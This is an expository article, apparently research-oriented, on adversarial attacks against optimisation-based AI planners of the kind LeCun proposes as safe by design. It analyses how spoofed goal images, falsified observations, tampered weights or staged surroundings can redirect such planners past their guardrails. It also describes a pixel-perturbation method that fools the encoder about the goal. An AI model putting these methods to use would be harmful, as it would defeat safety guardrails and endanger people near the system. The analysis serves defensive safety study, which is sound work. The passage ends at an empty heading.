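# Adversarial manipulation of optimisation-based planning systems

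## How an optimisation-based planner works, and why it is said to be safe by design

An optimisation-based planner chooses its actions by searching, at run time, for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost. It needs a model that predicts where a sequence of actions would lead, and a cost function that assigns a number to each predicted outcome. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) dates the standard use of predictive models in optimal control to the 1950s. Engineers supplied the model in classical control, whereas in newer systems a neural network learns it from video and other recorded experience.

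Adversarial manipulation of an optimisation-based planner means deliberately changing something it relies on so that it fails or does something its owner did not ask for. An attacker might alter the picture of the goal, the camera image, the trained model or the objects in the room. Whether this can lead a planner into harmful behaviour matters more now that LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, recommends such planners as a safer basis for advanced AI than large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. He claims that a planner can be safe by construction.

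### The planning loop

Push-T, a common test task, illustrates the loop. A round agent on a flat board has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. The planner receives only the current camera frame and one image of the finished arrangement.

1. A trained network, the encoder, compresses the current frame into a short vector of numbers, the latent state. It does the same with the goal image.
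2. The planner proposes candidate action sequences, each a few moves long.
3. A second trained network, the predictor, takes the latent state and the first action of a candidate and outputs the next latent state. It repeats this for every action in the sequence.
4. The cost function scores the predicted states. One part, the task objective, measures how far they are from the goal. The other part, the guardrails, measures how far they stray into states that the designers want to exclude.
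5. The planner keeps the cheapest sequence it has found and executes only the first action, or the first few.
6. A new camera frame arrives and the whole procedure starts again.

Control engineers call this routine model predictive control (MPC). The planner replans in the last step because predictions get worse the further ahead they reach. If the block slips sideways, the next frame shows it and the next plan allows for it. However, replanning corrects only what a new observation reveals, so it does not correct a wrong goal image, which the planner takes as given throughout.

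In symbols, the planner solves

$$a^\star_{0:H-1} = \arg\min_{a_{0:H-1}} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \Big[ C_{\text{task}}(\hat{s}_t, g) + \lambda\, C_{\text{guard}}(\hat{s}_t) \Big]$$

$$\text{where } \hat{s}_0 = \text{Enc}(o), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = \text{Pred}(\hat{s}_t, a_t).$$

Here *o* is the current observation, *g* the goal, *H* the number of steps in the plan (the horizon) and λ the weight of the guardrails relative to the task. The hats mark states that the encoder and the predictor compute, and both parts of the cost apply only to those states. The goal *g* does not appear in the guardrail term, so that term is the same for every task.

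Designers can also write the guardrail as a hard constraint, so that the search rejects any sequence with a predicted violation, however well it performs the task. A penalty instead lets the planner trade safety for task performance. With λ = 10, the planner will accept a violation of size 1 whenever that lowers the task term of the objective by more than 10. A hard constraint rules out this trade, but it can leave the planner with no permissible plan. LeCun lists guardrails as terms of the objective in his lecture slides, but in conversation he describes them as limits that the system has to obey.

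When the predictor is a neural network, no formula gives the minimum directly, so the planner has to search for it. One widely used solver is the cross-entropy method (CEM). It starts with a probability distribution over action sequences, typically a bell curve for each action. It draws a batch of sequences from that distribution, runs each through the predictor and scores the results. It then keeps the best few, adjusts the distribution's mean and spread to fit them, and draws again. After enough rounds, the distribution narrows around a sequence that scores well, and the planner acts on that sequence. CEM needs only scores, not gradients, but it can't rule out a better sequence among those it never sampled.

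*LeWorldModel* (2026) introduced a planner of this type that learns directly from pixels. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives its standard settings on Push-T as 300 sampled sequences per round, 30 rounds and a horizon of five steps, each spanning five simulator frames. Each plan therefore requires 9,000 imagined sequences. Solvers can instead follow the gradient of the cost, which LeCun (2022) prefers where the model and the cost are smooth enough. Where they are not, he turns to tree search, dynamic programming and similar methods.

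### The world model

LeCun proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, for the world model. A model that predicts the next video frame pixel by pixel has to predict many details that are unpredictable or irrelevant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who needs to anticipate the cars around him but not the position of every leaf on the roadside trees. A JEPA avoids this problem by encoding both the present and the future and training a predictor to produce the second encoding from the first. The encoder can then leave out details that the predictor could not predict.

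A well-known training failure, called collapse, occurs when the encoder outputs the same vector for every image, which makes prediction trivially perfect but the model useless. LeWorldModel's training prevents this by adding a penalty that pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The trained encoder turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 192 numbers.

Planning then means minimising a distance between vectors. In LeWorldModel, the cost of a plan is the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the encoding of the goal image. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, uses a weighted sum of such distances over all the predicted steps. Neither cost has a guardrail term, so two of the planners closest to LeCun's design lack the safety half of the formula. The omission is understandable, because these are research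 systems on toy tasks, where there is little to guard against.

### From intrinsic cost to guardrails

LeCun's 2022 paper sets out an architecture of six modules: perception, a world model, a short-term memory, an actor that searches for actions, a cost module, and a configurator that adjusts the other five to the task at hand. Safety rests mainly on the cost module, which adds up two kinds of term:

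$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

The *IC* terms make up the intrinsic cost, which designers hard-wire and training does not change. LeCun's examples for a robot include overload, dangerous heat and low battery, along with drives to stand up or to seek human company. Meta AI's summary adds the violation of hard-coded behavioural constraints. The *TC* terms make up the critic, a trainable network that retrieves past states and the intrinsic costs that followed them from memory, and learns to predict those costs from the states. The critic lets the planner account for consequences beyond its horizon and lets the configurator set intermediate goals.

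LeCun keeps the intrinsic cost fixed, ruling out both learning and outside modification, because otherwise the agent's behaviour could collapse or drift towards something bad. But the configurator sets the weights *u* and *v*, and an immutable term with a weight of zero has no effect on the plan. LeCun warned that complex modulation of the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails", and suggested a simple adjustment of weights instead. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a commentary on the proposal, objects that he specifies neither what the guardrail terms are nor how the configurator learns to adjust them. Steven Byrnes also criticises the cost module, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

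A less discussed gap in the safety argument is that it covers only one of the 2022 architecture's two ways of acting. In "Mode-2" the system plans as described above. In "Mode-1" a policy network maps the perceived state directly to an action, without using the world model or the cost. Mode-1 exists because planning is slow, and LeCun proposes to train the policy network to imitate the plans that Mode-2 finds. A good imitation of safe plans will usually be safe, but the design does not guarantee this, because Mode-1 skips the run-time optimisation on which the safety argument rests.

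By the following year, safety had gone from a minor part of the proposal to a central one. In slides for a lecture at MIT in July 2023, LeCun (2023) split the cost into a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, and a guardrail objective, which he defined as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, kept this definition and applied the guardrail costs to every predicted state and the task cost to the last one. He described the procedure as identical to MPC. He also extended it to planning at several levels, with guardrails at each level. For a trip from New York University to Paris, the top level minimises the distance to Paris and sets the level below a subgoal of getting to the airport. That level then plans how to reach the street and find a taxi.

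The Harvard slides also sum up the safety claim, which is that advanced AI should be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is extra training that adjusts an existing model's behaviour, and LLM developers rely on it to make their systems refuse harmful requests. LeCun argues that such training only makes good behaviour likely, whereas a planner has its limits built into the procedure that produces its actions.

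### The case for safety by construction

LeCun made the argument most clearly in July 2025, in a public conversation with Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*. In the transcript, Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he says that a prompt only weakly specifies an LLM's objective, because its effect depends entirely on the model's training. He says the system in his architecture "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails". Some of the guardrails he has in mind are very simple. Crest Africa quotes his reply to Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, who wants AI systems to have something like maternal instincts. LeCun agreed with the general idea and gave "don't run people over" as an example of a rule to hard-wire.

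He also argues in the 2022 paper that an objective is easier to write than a complete behaviour and more robust, because a planner can find another way to the same end when conditions change, while a programmed routine breaks. His Harvard slides compare designing objectives to making laws, which societies have long done to govern people and what he calls superhuman entities. He expects progress to be gradual, with systems at the level of a rat or a cat coming before anything like human intelligence, which would leave time to learn how to make them safe.

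LeCun told Thompson that an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to people as the next jetliner is to blow up. He said jetliners are safe because engineers spent decades making engines and airframes reliable, and that AI will become safe the same way, through a design that makes safety possible and then long work on the details. Thompson objected that aviation is among the most heavily regulated industries in the world, while AI is barely regulated. LeCun answered that medical and driver-assistance systems already need testing and official approval, and that chatbots don't need them because they can do little damage.

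The comparison is a good argument that safe design is feasible, but a poor estimate of present risk, because these planners have not yet had decades of engineering. LeCun said that designing objectives and guardrails to keep a system from doing dangerous things was "not a solved problem", though not infeasible. Neither man pointed out that jetliner accident rates mostly describe failures nobody chose, while an attacker looks for the one rare condition under which a system fails. A low failure rate in ordinary use is weak evidence that this condition is hard to find.

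In February 2026 LeCun restated his position against Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him and Hinton. LeCun had left Meta by then, and Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026) lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. A personal blog, *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), reproduces a post that it attributes to him. According to the post, Bengio had told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, like an idealised scientist, because goals could give them dangerous drives. The post rejects this because no system can do anything useful without an objective. It agrees with Bengio that LLMs are intrinsically unsafe, but argues that this is because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. The remedy it proposes is a system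 that *must* fulfil the goal people give it and *must* respect the guardrails.

LeCun's and Bengio's positions are closer than the post makes them sound. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* proposes a predictive system called Scientist AI that could check the actions of a separate, untrusted agent. It would estimate whether a proposed action is likely to cause harm, and block the action if so. LeCun instead puts the check inside the search, so that the planner never selects a harmful plan. Both approaches predict harm before a plan is executed, so their safety depends on that prediction being right.

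### What the guarantee covers

Taken literally, LeCun's claim is mathematically correct. If the guardrail is a hard constraint and the solver enforces it, the planner will not return a sequence with a predicted violation. But the owner cares about violations in the world, and a sequence with no predicted violations is guaranteed to cause no real ones only if several conditions hold.

The encoder has to get the present state right. A car with a fixed rule against hitting people applies that rule to people as they appear in its latent state. If the encoding puts a pedestrian on the pavement when she is in the road, the car can satisfy the rule and still hit her. The predictor also has to be right about what happens next. Wang and colleagues point out that small one-step errors add up over a plan, so that actions which succeed in the model's rollouts fail in reality. Finally, the danger has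 to fall within the planning horizon, which is still short in LeWorldModel. Beyond the horizon, the 2022 design relies on the critic, which is a trained network rather than an immutable one.

The guardrail itself is also hard to write, because a rule such as "do not run people over" has to be expressed as a function of 192 unlabelled numbers. When Bhosikar and colleagues looked for the position of the block in LeWorldModel's latent state, they found it spread over about half of the active dimensions, with no single direction that represented it across scenes. A guardrail on such a state would probably need a learned component to extract the relevant facts. Designers could freeze that component and call it immutable, but it could still be inaccurate.

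In the Harvard lecture, LeCun lists planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space among the open problems. He does not claim there that his planners resist attack. He comes closest to the subject when answering a question about bad people who get hold of powerful AI, saying that the good side's "AI police" will take theirs down. He does not address what happens when an attacker tampers with someone else's system.

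### What an attacker may control

The formula shows where an attacker can interfere. The most direct way is to supply or alter the goal image, *g*, which changes what the task objective measures. The search then optimises for the attacker's goal as effectively as it did for the original. The second way is to falsify the observation, *o*, which gives the planner a wrong starting state and carries the error into every prediction in the plan.

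An attacker may instead change the weights, the trained numbers inside the encoder, the predictor or the critic. Research groups now share trained world models for others to build on, so a tampered model could reach many users. Changing the weights differs from a white-box attack, in which the attacker reads the weights to work out which input will have the desired effect but does not alter them.

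Bhosikar and colleagues assume an attacker who can change the goal image, the live camera frame or both, by no more than a small fixed amount per pixel. The attacker can also read the public encoder weights and produce an image of the false scene that the encoder should register. The model, the solver and its random seeds are out of the attacker's reach. Bhosikar and colleagues contrast this with a supply-chain attack by Riaño and colleagues, in which the victim downloads a poisoned model and the inputs are clean.

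Finally, an attacker with no access to the computer can act through the planner's surroundings, by putting an object in view or behaving in a way that the planner has to react to. LeCun's 2022 paper notes that the world is especially hard to predict when it contains "potentially adversarial" agents, and for games it has the planner search for the opponent's most damaging replies. This worst-case planning helps against moves that the world model can represent, but gives no protection when the representation itself is false.

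An attacker with write access to the cost function would need no other capability, because they could delete the guardrail term. LeCun rules this out by requiring that the intrinsic cost be closed to outside modification, which is more a matter of ordinary computer security than of planning.

### Degradation, redirection and harm

Attacks on planners can end in three ways, and treating them as one causes much confusion. Two of these are degradation and redirection. In degradation, the task fails. For example, the block on the Push-T board ends up somewhere useless, which a dirty lens might also have caused. In redirection, the planner pursues a goal the attacker chose, and the block ends up where the attacker wanted it. Both count as failures and lower the success rate, so an experimenter who claims redirection also has to measure how close the outcome came to the attacker's goal.

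In LeCun's claim, harm means that the planner does what its guardrails were meant to prevent. Harm and redirection can each occur without the other. A delivery robot with a false address and sound guardrails will take the parcel to the wrong house without running anybody over. A car can hit a pedestrian who is missing from its camera image while driving to the destination its owner chose.

An experiment can show harm in this sense only if the planner has a guardrail. LeWorldModel and AdaJEPA have cost functions that measure only distance to the goal, so attacks on these planners can demonstrate degradation or redirection, but not whether a guardrail would have held.

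## Why a fixed objective does not fix behaviour

The designers of an optimisation-based planner with immutable guardrails fix its rule for choosing a plan, but the plan it chooses also depends on its inputs. Similarly, a route-finding app minimises travel time on every trip, but its routes vary with the destination and the traffic.

### The planner as a function

Written as a function, the planner is

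$$a^\star(x) = \arg\min_{a} J(a; x)$$

where *a* is a whole plan, *J* is the total cost including the guardrails, and *x* stands for the conditioning inputs, meaning everything the planner takes as given when it optimises. The observation and the goal both belong to *x*. Fixing *J* fixes the mapping from inputs to plans, but it leaves the plan itself open.

Suppose an attacker can replace *x* with any input in some set *B(x)*, for example every image that differs from the true one by a few brightness levels per pixel. A harmful plan *a*ₕ is reachable if the set contains an input *x′* for which

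$$J(a_h; x') < J(a; x') \quad \text{for every other plan } a.$$

Whether such an input exists depends on the shape of *J* and the size of *B(x)*, not on whether *J* is fixed.

Some guardrails hold whatever input the attacker supplies. A cap on motor speed depends only on the action, so false input cannot lift it. LeCun's example of not running people over is vulnerable to false input because the planner can apply it only to people it has perceived.

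*Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners* (Vemprala and Kapoor, 2020) makes the same split for robots that plan collision-free paths. One part of the cost covers desired properties of the path, such as smoothness, and depends only on the path. The other part penalises collisions and also depends on the positions of obstacles, which the robot does not control. A second robot in the same space is one of those obstacles, so it can change the cost that the first robot minimises by moving, without any access to the first robot's software.

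A planner that minimises cost chooses the lowest-cost plan, so only the ranking of the plans affects its choice. *On Differentiating Parameterized Argmin and Argmax Problems with Application to Bi-level Optimization* (Gould, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) shows that the minimiser stays the same when an increasing function, such as an exponential, is applied to the whole cost. Designers therefore gain nothing by multiplying every cost by a thousand. An attacker only has to make a harmful plan look better than the alternatives, even if it still looks bad.

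### Two corridors

A robot can reach its destination through corridor A, which is 10 metres long, or corridor B, which is 14. It adds a guardrail penalty to each corridor's length and picks the lower total. The penalty is 20 times the estimated probability that a person is in the corridor. The robot's estimates are 0.9 for A and 0.05 for B, and both are sound. The totals are 10 + 18 = 28 for A and 14 + 1 = 15 for B, so the robot takes B and avoids the person.

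The table shows the results of three attacks, first with the penalty alone and then with an added hard limit that excludes any corridor whose estimate exceeds 0.5.

| Situation | Cost of A | Cost of B | Choice with the penalty | Choice with the hard limit added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 28 | 15 | B | B |
| Estimate for A spoofed to 0.1 | 12 | 15 | A | A |
| B lengthened to 40 metres | 28 | 41 | A | B |
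| Estimate for B spoofed to 0.6 | 28 | 26 | B | Neither: the robot halts |

Spoofing the estimate for A works by hiding the person. Any value below 0.25 is enough, because A's objective value is then less than 15. The hard limit does not help, since the false estimate also satisfies it. The attack would be even easier if the designers used the limit instead of the penalty, because A is the shorter corridor and the planner would choose it at any estimate up to 0.5.

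An attacker can lengthen B without deceiving the robot, for example by blocking the direct way through it. The robot's estimates are all correct, and it goes past the person because the detour now scores worse under its objective. The hard limit helps here because it excludes A however long B becomes.

The limit also creates a weakness. If the attacker leaves the estimate for A at 0.9 and raises the estimate for B to 0.6, no permissible route remains and the robot halts. Stopping in a corridor only degrades the robot's performance, but a car that stops on a motorway can cause an accident.

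A heavier penalty might seem to solve the problem. With a weight of λ instead of 20, the robot takes A when

$$p_A < p_B + \frac{4}{\lambda},$$

where the two *p*'s are the estimated probabilities and 4 is the difference in length. At λ = 2,000 the attacker has to push the estimate for A below 0.052 instead of 0.25. That is harder, but no weight protects the robot once A looks as empty as B. Against the lengthening attack a heavier penalty works much better. B has to exceed 27 metres at λ = 20, and 1,710 metres at λ = 2,000. So designers can buy protection against someone who makes safety expensive, but not against someone who falsifies the evidence of danger.

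### How far a small error moves the plan

The corridors offer only two choices. Most planners choose from a continuous range, such as steering angles, and there calculus gives the effect of a small input error. At a smooth minimum the slope of the cost with respect to the action is zero:

$$J_a(a^\star(x), x) = 0.$$

This has to stay true as *x* changes, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to *x* is also zero:

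$$J_{aa}\frac{da^\star}{dx} + J_{ax} = 0, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad \frac{da^\star}{dx} = -J_{aa}^{-1} J_{ax}.$$

Gould and colleagues derive this formula for one variable and for many. *J*ₐₐ is the curvature of the cost around the chosen action, and *J*ₐₓ measures how much the input changes the cost's slope with respect to the action. When the curvature is high, a small change in slope barely moves the action, but when it is low, the same change moves the action a long way.

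For an input *x* and action *a*, the cost *J* = *ka*²/2 − *xa* has its minimum at *a* = *x*/*k*. An input error of 0.1 therefore moves the chosen action by 0.1 when *k* = 1 and by 10 when *k* = 0.01. Under the true cost, the loss from acting on an input that is off by Δ is Δ²/(2*k*), so it rises from 0.005 to 0.5. That is still small for a move of 10, because the cost is nearly flat around its minimum when *k* is small. The move can still be harmful, because people may care about a difference between actions that barely changes the cost.

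For MPC, the formula has a direct physical meaning. *Sensitivity-based dynamic performance assessment for model predictive control with Gaussian noise* (2022) equates a controller's gain, or how strongly it responds, with the sensitivity of its first action to the current state. An attacker who shifts the state estimate slightly will therefore shift the next action by roughly that amount times the gain.

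Constraints complicate the calculation. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) obtains the corresponding derivative from the optimality conditions and the active constraints, which are those holding exactly at the limit. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists three conditions that guarantee its existence:

- The active constraints are independent of one another, so none merely duplicates the others.
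- The cost curves upwards in every direction that the constraints leave open.
- Every active constraint makes a difference, in that loosening it would lower the cost.

The last condition fails when the best plan is exactly at a limit that is not yet holding it back. The plan can then respond differently to further changes in different directions, because the limit restricts its movement only one way.

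Vemprala and Kapoor use curvature for a different kind of attack. An adversary positions itself so that the valley in the objective is very steep in one direction and nearly flat in another, which slows the solver or makes it fail.

### When the plan jumps

The formula describes how one minimum moves, but a cost function can have several minima. For example, a robot approaching a pillar can have one good plan that passes it on the left and another that passes it on the right, but averaging the two plans gives a path that hits the pillar.

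A simple cost with this shape is

$$J(a; x) = (a^2 - 1)^2 - xa,$$

where an action near −1 means passing on the left and one near +1 means passing on the right. If *x* is 0.01, the right-hand valley is slightly deeper and the best action is close to +1. If *x* is −0.01, the best action is close to −1. The curvature at the bottom of each valley is about 8, so the sensitivity formula predicts that an input change of 0.02 will move the action by 0.0025. The best action actually moves by about 2, some 800 times as far, because the lowest point is now in the other valley. Gould and colleagues find that their formula still holds at each of several stationary points, but they warn that a procedure relying on it has to take care when the solution jumps between them.

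Strong convexity rules out such jumps. A strongly convex cost curves upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere. *Input-to-State Stability of a Bilevel Proximal Gradient Descent Algorithm* (2022) uses the standard result that such a problem has exactly one minimiser, which is locally Lipschitz continuous, so near a given input the plan changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Planners that have to avoid obstacles rarely have strongly convex costs, and there is no reason to expect them in planners that minimise distances through a neural network.

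A single jump between two routes does little harm if they really are equally good. Repeated jumps are more worrying. MPC replans after every few moves, so an attacker who keeps changing which route scores better could make the robot swerve left and right in turn while it continues towards the pillar.

### The worst attack on a sequence of decisions

An attacker who can interfere repeatedly may accept a small effect now to set up a larger one later. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) worked out the mathematics of such attacks in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They studied policies, which are rules that map each perceived state to an action or to probabilities over actions. Their theory also covers a planner that plans afresh from every observation, because such a planner is a policy in this sense.

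The state-adversarial model extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice. In each state *s* of a Markov decision process, the agent takes an action *a*, receives a reward *R* and moves to a new state *s′* with probability *p*(*s′*|*s*, *a*). The value of a policy is the sum of its expected future rewards, with each further step discounted by a factor γ just below 1. The state-adversarial version adds an attacker who replaces the state that the agent perceives with another from a permitted set *B(s)*. The attacker doesn't change the true state, which still determines the results of the action the agent chooses based on the false one.

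For a fixed policy π, finding the best attack turns out to be an ordinary decision problem with the attacker as the agent. The attacker's available actions are the false states, and the attacker gains whatever the victim loses. The victim's value under the best attack satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big].$$

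To solve this equation, one starts with a value of zero for every state. For each true state, one tries every permitted false state, works out the reward and future value that would follow, and keeps the lowest result. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeating this step converges on the solution, and that the attacker never needs to randomise.

The reward can represent whatever the designers care about. If it is set to −1 for every guardrail violation and 0 otherwise, the same procedure finds the attack that causes the most violations instead of the one that most disrupts the task. However, the procedure requires a known world with few enough states to list, so it is mainly a theoretical tool.

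#### The bound on lost value

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an attack can cost:

$$\max_s \big[V(s) - \tilde V(s)\big] \le \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big),$$

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R|.$$

*V* is the value without an attack. *D*ₜᵥ, the total variation distance, measures how much the action probabilities change when the false state replaces the true one. It is 0 if they stay the same and 1 if the two sets of actions don't overlap. If no permitted falsification changes what the agent does, the agent loses no value.

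The bound is a very weak numerical guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, no policy can earn more than 100, yet α is 19,802. The bound guarantees a loss below 10 only if the action probabilities shift by less than about 0.0005. For a planner that always returns a single best action, the distance is either 0 or 1, so the bound guarantees nothing once any permitted input changes an action.

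Zhang and colleagues trained policies with a penalty for changing the action when the perceived state changes slightly. In Humanoid, a simulated walking task, the strongest of their attacks cut an ordinary policy's score from 5,271 to 884. A policy trained with the penalty scored 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest one.

#### Why the best policy can be the worst choice

The 2020 paper uses a toy world with three states and two actions to show that false state reports can defeat an optimal policy. In each state, exactly one action earns a point. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the optimal policy is worth 100 from any starting state. The attacker may report any of the three states, so it can always report one whose correct action is wrong in the true state, reducing the optimal policy's value to 0. A policy that ignores the state and chooses by coin toss earns 50 with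 or without the attacker, because its choices don't depend on the reports.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. This fails under attack in the toy world, where none of the eight deterministic policies matches the coin toss from every starting state. The toy world also has no optimal policy among those that respond only to the current report. Always choosing the first action is worth 100 from two of the states but 0 from the third, and no policy of this kind can raise the 0 without lowering one of the other values. This matters for LeCun's proposal because always choosing the exact minimiser is a deterministic policy, so an attacker who knows the objective can predict its response to any false input.

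The toy attacker is unrealistically strong, but a weaker one can also succeed. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let an attacker misreport an agent's position on a grid by only one square. They computed the agent's policy exactly and stored it in a table, without using a neural network. The agent reached its target easily without interference, but repeatedly ran into a trap under the best attack. Better perception networks alone would therefore not solve the problem, because the best action for the reported state can be wrong for the true one.

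The same paper extends the attack to larger problems by training a second neural network to choose the false states. This attack requires running the victim and observing the results, but not access to its weights. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, it lowered the score from 5,687 to −872, which meant the robot moved backwards. Random noise of the same maximum size left the score at 5,261. Robustness to ordinary sensor noise is therefore poor evidence of robustness to an attacker.

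On the grid, a policy that remembered past observations almost eliminated the effect of the attack. However, Zhang and colleagues computed that policy against one fixed attacker, so the result doesn't show how well the policy would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

### When the safety claim would hold

None of this makes safety by construction impossible. It does mean that the construction has to include more than the objective. Let *C(a)* be the true cost of a plan, and suppose that the planner's predicted cost is never off by more than ε. Suppose also that the solver finds a plan whose predicted cost is within δ of the lowest. The true cost of the chosen plan *â* then satisfies

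$$C(\hat a) \le \min_a C(a) + 2\varepsilon + \delta.$$

The error counts twice because the planner may underestimate the cost of the chosen plan by ε and overestimate the cost of the best plan by the same amount. If the true cost of every harmful plan exceeds that of the best safe plan by more than 2ε + δ, the planner cannot choose a harmful plan.

In the corridor example, the margin between A and B is 28 − 15 = 13. If the solver always finds the optimum, the robot is safe as long as each cost is off by less than 6.5, which means an error of less than 0.325 in each probability. An attacker can raise the errors, shrink the margin, or do both. Adding six metres to B reduces the margin to 7 and the tolerable error to 0.175. Designers who know the objective can do this arithmetic in advance, which is an advantage of explicit objectives. The guarantee depends on five conditions.

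The objective must rank every harmful plan below some safe alternative, including in situations that an attacker sets up. The robot with the lengthened corridor fails this requirement because its objective penalises a 30-metre detour more than endangering a person.

The estimation error needs a bound that covers the worst permitted input, not just typical noise. Bhosikar and colleagues found that random noise moved LeWorldModel's latent state by at most 0.42, whereas making the encoder register the block in a false place took a shift of 7 to 18. Perturbations they chose deliberately moved the latent state most of that distance, with changes no larger per pixel than the noise. Worst-case bounds are achievable in simple settings. Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a policy for the video game Pong and proved that changing each pixel by up to one brightness level could not alter any of its actions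 during play. For the busier game RoadRunner, they could prove this for only 47.5% of actions. Both policies choose moves directly, without a search.

The world model's predictions have to stay within the error budget for every plan the search may consider. Control theorists can calculate the effect of small model errors. *Sensitivity of Optimal Control Solutions and Quantities of Interest* (2025) derives how an optimal solution shifts when the functions inside the model change, and *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control* (2024) bounds the change in an MPC controller's optimal cost when the state or the model's parameters are perturbed. Both rely on regularity conditions like those needed for the sensitivity formula. These analyses do not cover a learned model that is badly wrong about an unusual plan.

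The solver has to find the optimum or come close to it. If a sampling solver never tries corridor B, the robot takes A at a cost of 28 even though every input is correct. Hard limits depend less on the solver, because the planner can check the plan it has found and reject it if it violates a limit, without knowing whether a better plan exists.

Finally, the goal channel has to be restricted, because whoever sets the goal also decides which plans the planner chooses between. If an attacker sends the robot to a door halfway along corridor A, every plan that completes the errand passes the person. The guardrail then adds the same 18 to each of these plans, so it no longer affects their ranking. It can still keep the robot from going at all, but only if abandoning the errand has a lower total cost. A hard limit would stop the robot, but it would not stop a goal whose harm no guardrail describes.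 Restricting the channel means controlling both who may set a goal and which goals the planner accepts. For planners such as LeWorldModel, which receive the goal as a picture, it also means protecting the pixels, because the encoder can register a different scene even when an authorised user has chosen the right picture.

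## Attacks through the goal the planner is given

A planner pursues whatever goal it receives, so anyone who can set or alter the goal can steer the planner without tampering with its cost function, world model or camera. The attacker may be an authorised user with bad intentions, or an outsider who changes the goal an honest user has set.

### Openly harmful goals

The simplest attack is to give the planner a harmful goal directly. If a user gives *LeWorldModel*'s planner a picture of the block somewhere it should never be, the planner will try to push it there, because its cost function measures only the distance to the goal. In LeCun's full design, the guardrails would be the only obstacle to such a goal. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives an openly harmful goal to a planner of this kind with guardrails in place, so the argument rests on the mathematics.

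Suppose a robot is in a corridor too narrow for it to get past the person ahead. Its guardrail is a penalty for coming within one metre of anybody. A user sends it to a point *g* metres beyond the person, and the task cost is the squared distance to that point. If the robot stops *d* metres short of the person, with *d* between 0 and 1, its total cost is

$$(d+g)^2 + \lambda(1-d)^2, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad d = \frac{\lambda - g}{\lambda + 1}.$$

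With λ = 10 and a goal at the person's own position (*g* = 0), the robot stops at 0.91 metres, slightly inside the limit. With a goal two metres beyond the person it stops at 0.73 metres, and with a goal ten metres beyond it drives right up to them. The guardrail is the same each time, but a more distant goal makes each centimetre of progress worth more, until the penalty no longer outweighs it. At λ = 1,000 the robot stops at 0.99 metres with the ten-metre goal, and the user would need a goal a kilometre away to cause contact.

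A hard limit stops the robot at one metre whatever the goal. Designers who prefer a penalty can instead cap the task cost, which limits how strongly any goal can influence the plan. LeWorldModel's cost has an approximate, unintended cap. Bhosikar and colleagues found that moving the block 32 pixels produces 88% of the typical latent distance between unrelated scenes, so moving the goal further away adds little to the cost.

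Even a hard limit prevents only the harm it was written to cover. A user could give a warehouse robot a goal image of crates stacked in front of a fire exit. The robot can keep its distance from everybody, stay under its speed limit and still block the exit. To prevent this, the designers would have to foresee the problem and add a guardrail against it, because the planner has no other way to reject a goal.

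### Altering an honest user's goal

An outsider who cannot set the goal may still be able to tamper with it. Bhosikar and colleagues tested this on LeWorldModel by changing the goal image so slightly that a person would not notice.

Their attack starts from a counterfactual scene, which is identical to the real goal except that the block is somewhere else. They render a picture of this scene in the simulator and run it through the public encoder, which gives a target latent state *z*\*. They then look for an image that is almost the same as the real goal image *o*₉ but has the latent state of the false one:

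$$o' = \arg\min_{\|o' - o_g\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\| \text{Enc}(o') - z^\star \big\|^2.$$

The condition under the minimum means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. An ε of 4/255 allows a change of up to four levels on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The attacker needs the encoder's weights because the search follows the encoder's gradient. The search takes about half a second per image on one graphics processor.

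LeWorldModel is a convenient target because its latent distance depends mostly on the block, so a false block position amounts to a false goal. Moving the block by one pixel shifts the latent state by 0.82 on average, compared with 0.28 for moving the agent that pushes it. Bhosikar and colleagues found that copying only the block's position and angle from one scene into another reproduced 99% of the mean squared distance between the two scenes.

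A separate network, trained to estimate positions from latent states and not used in the attack, was used to check how the attack changed the encoder's output. With the false block 17 pixels from the true one, this network placed the block closer to the false position in 73% of scenes at a budget of 4/255 and in 98% at 8/255. Its estimate of the agent's position moved by about six pixels, so the attack mainly changed the block's encoded position, as intended.

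#### The effect on planning

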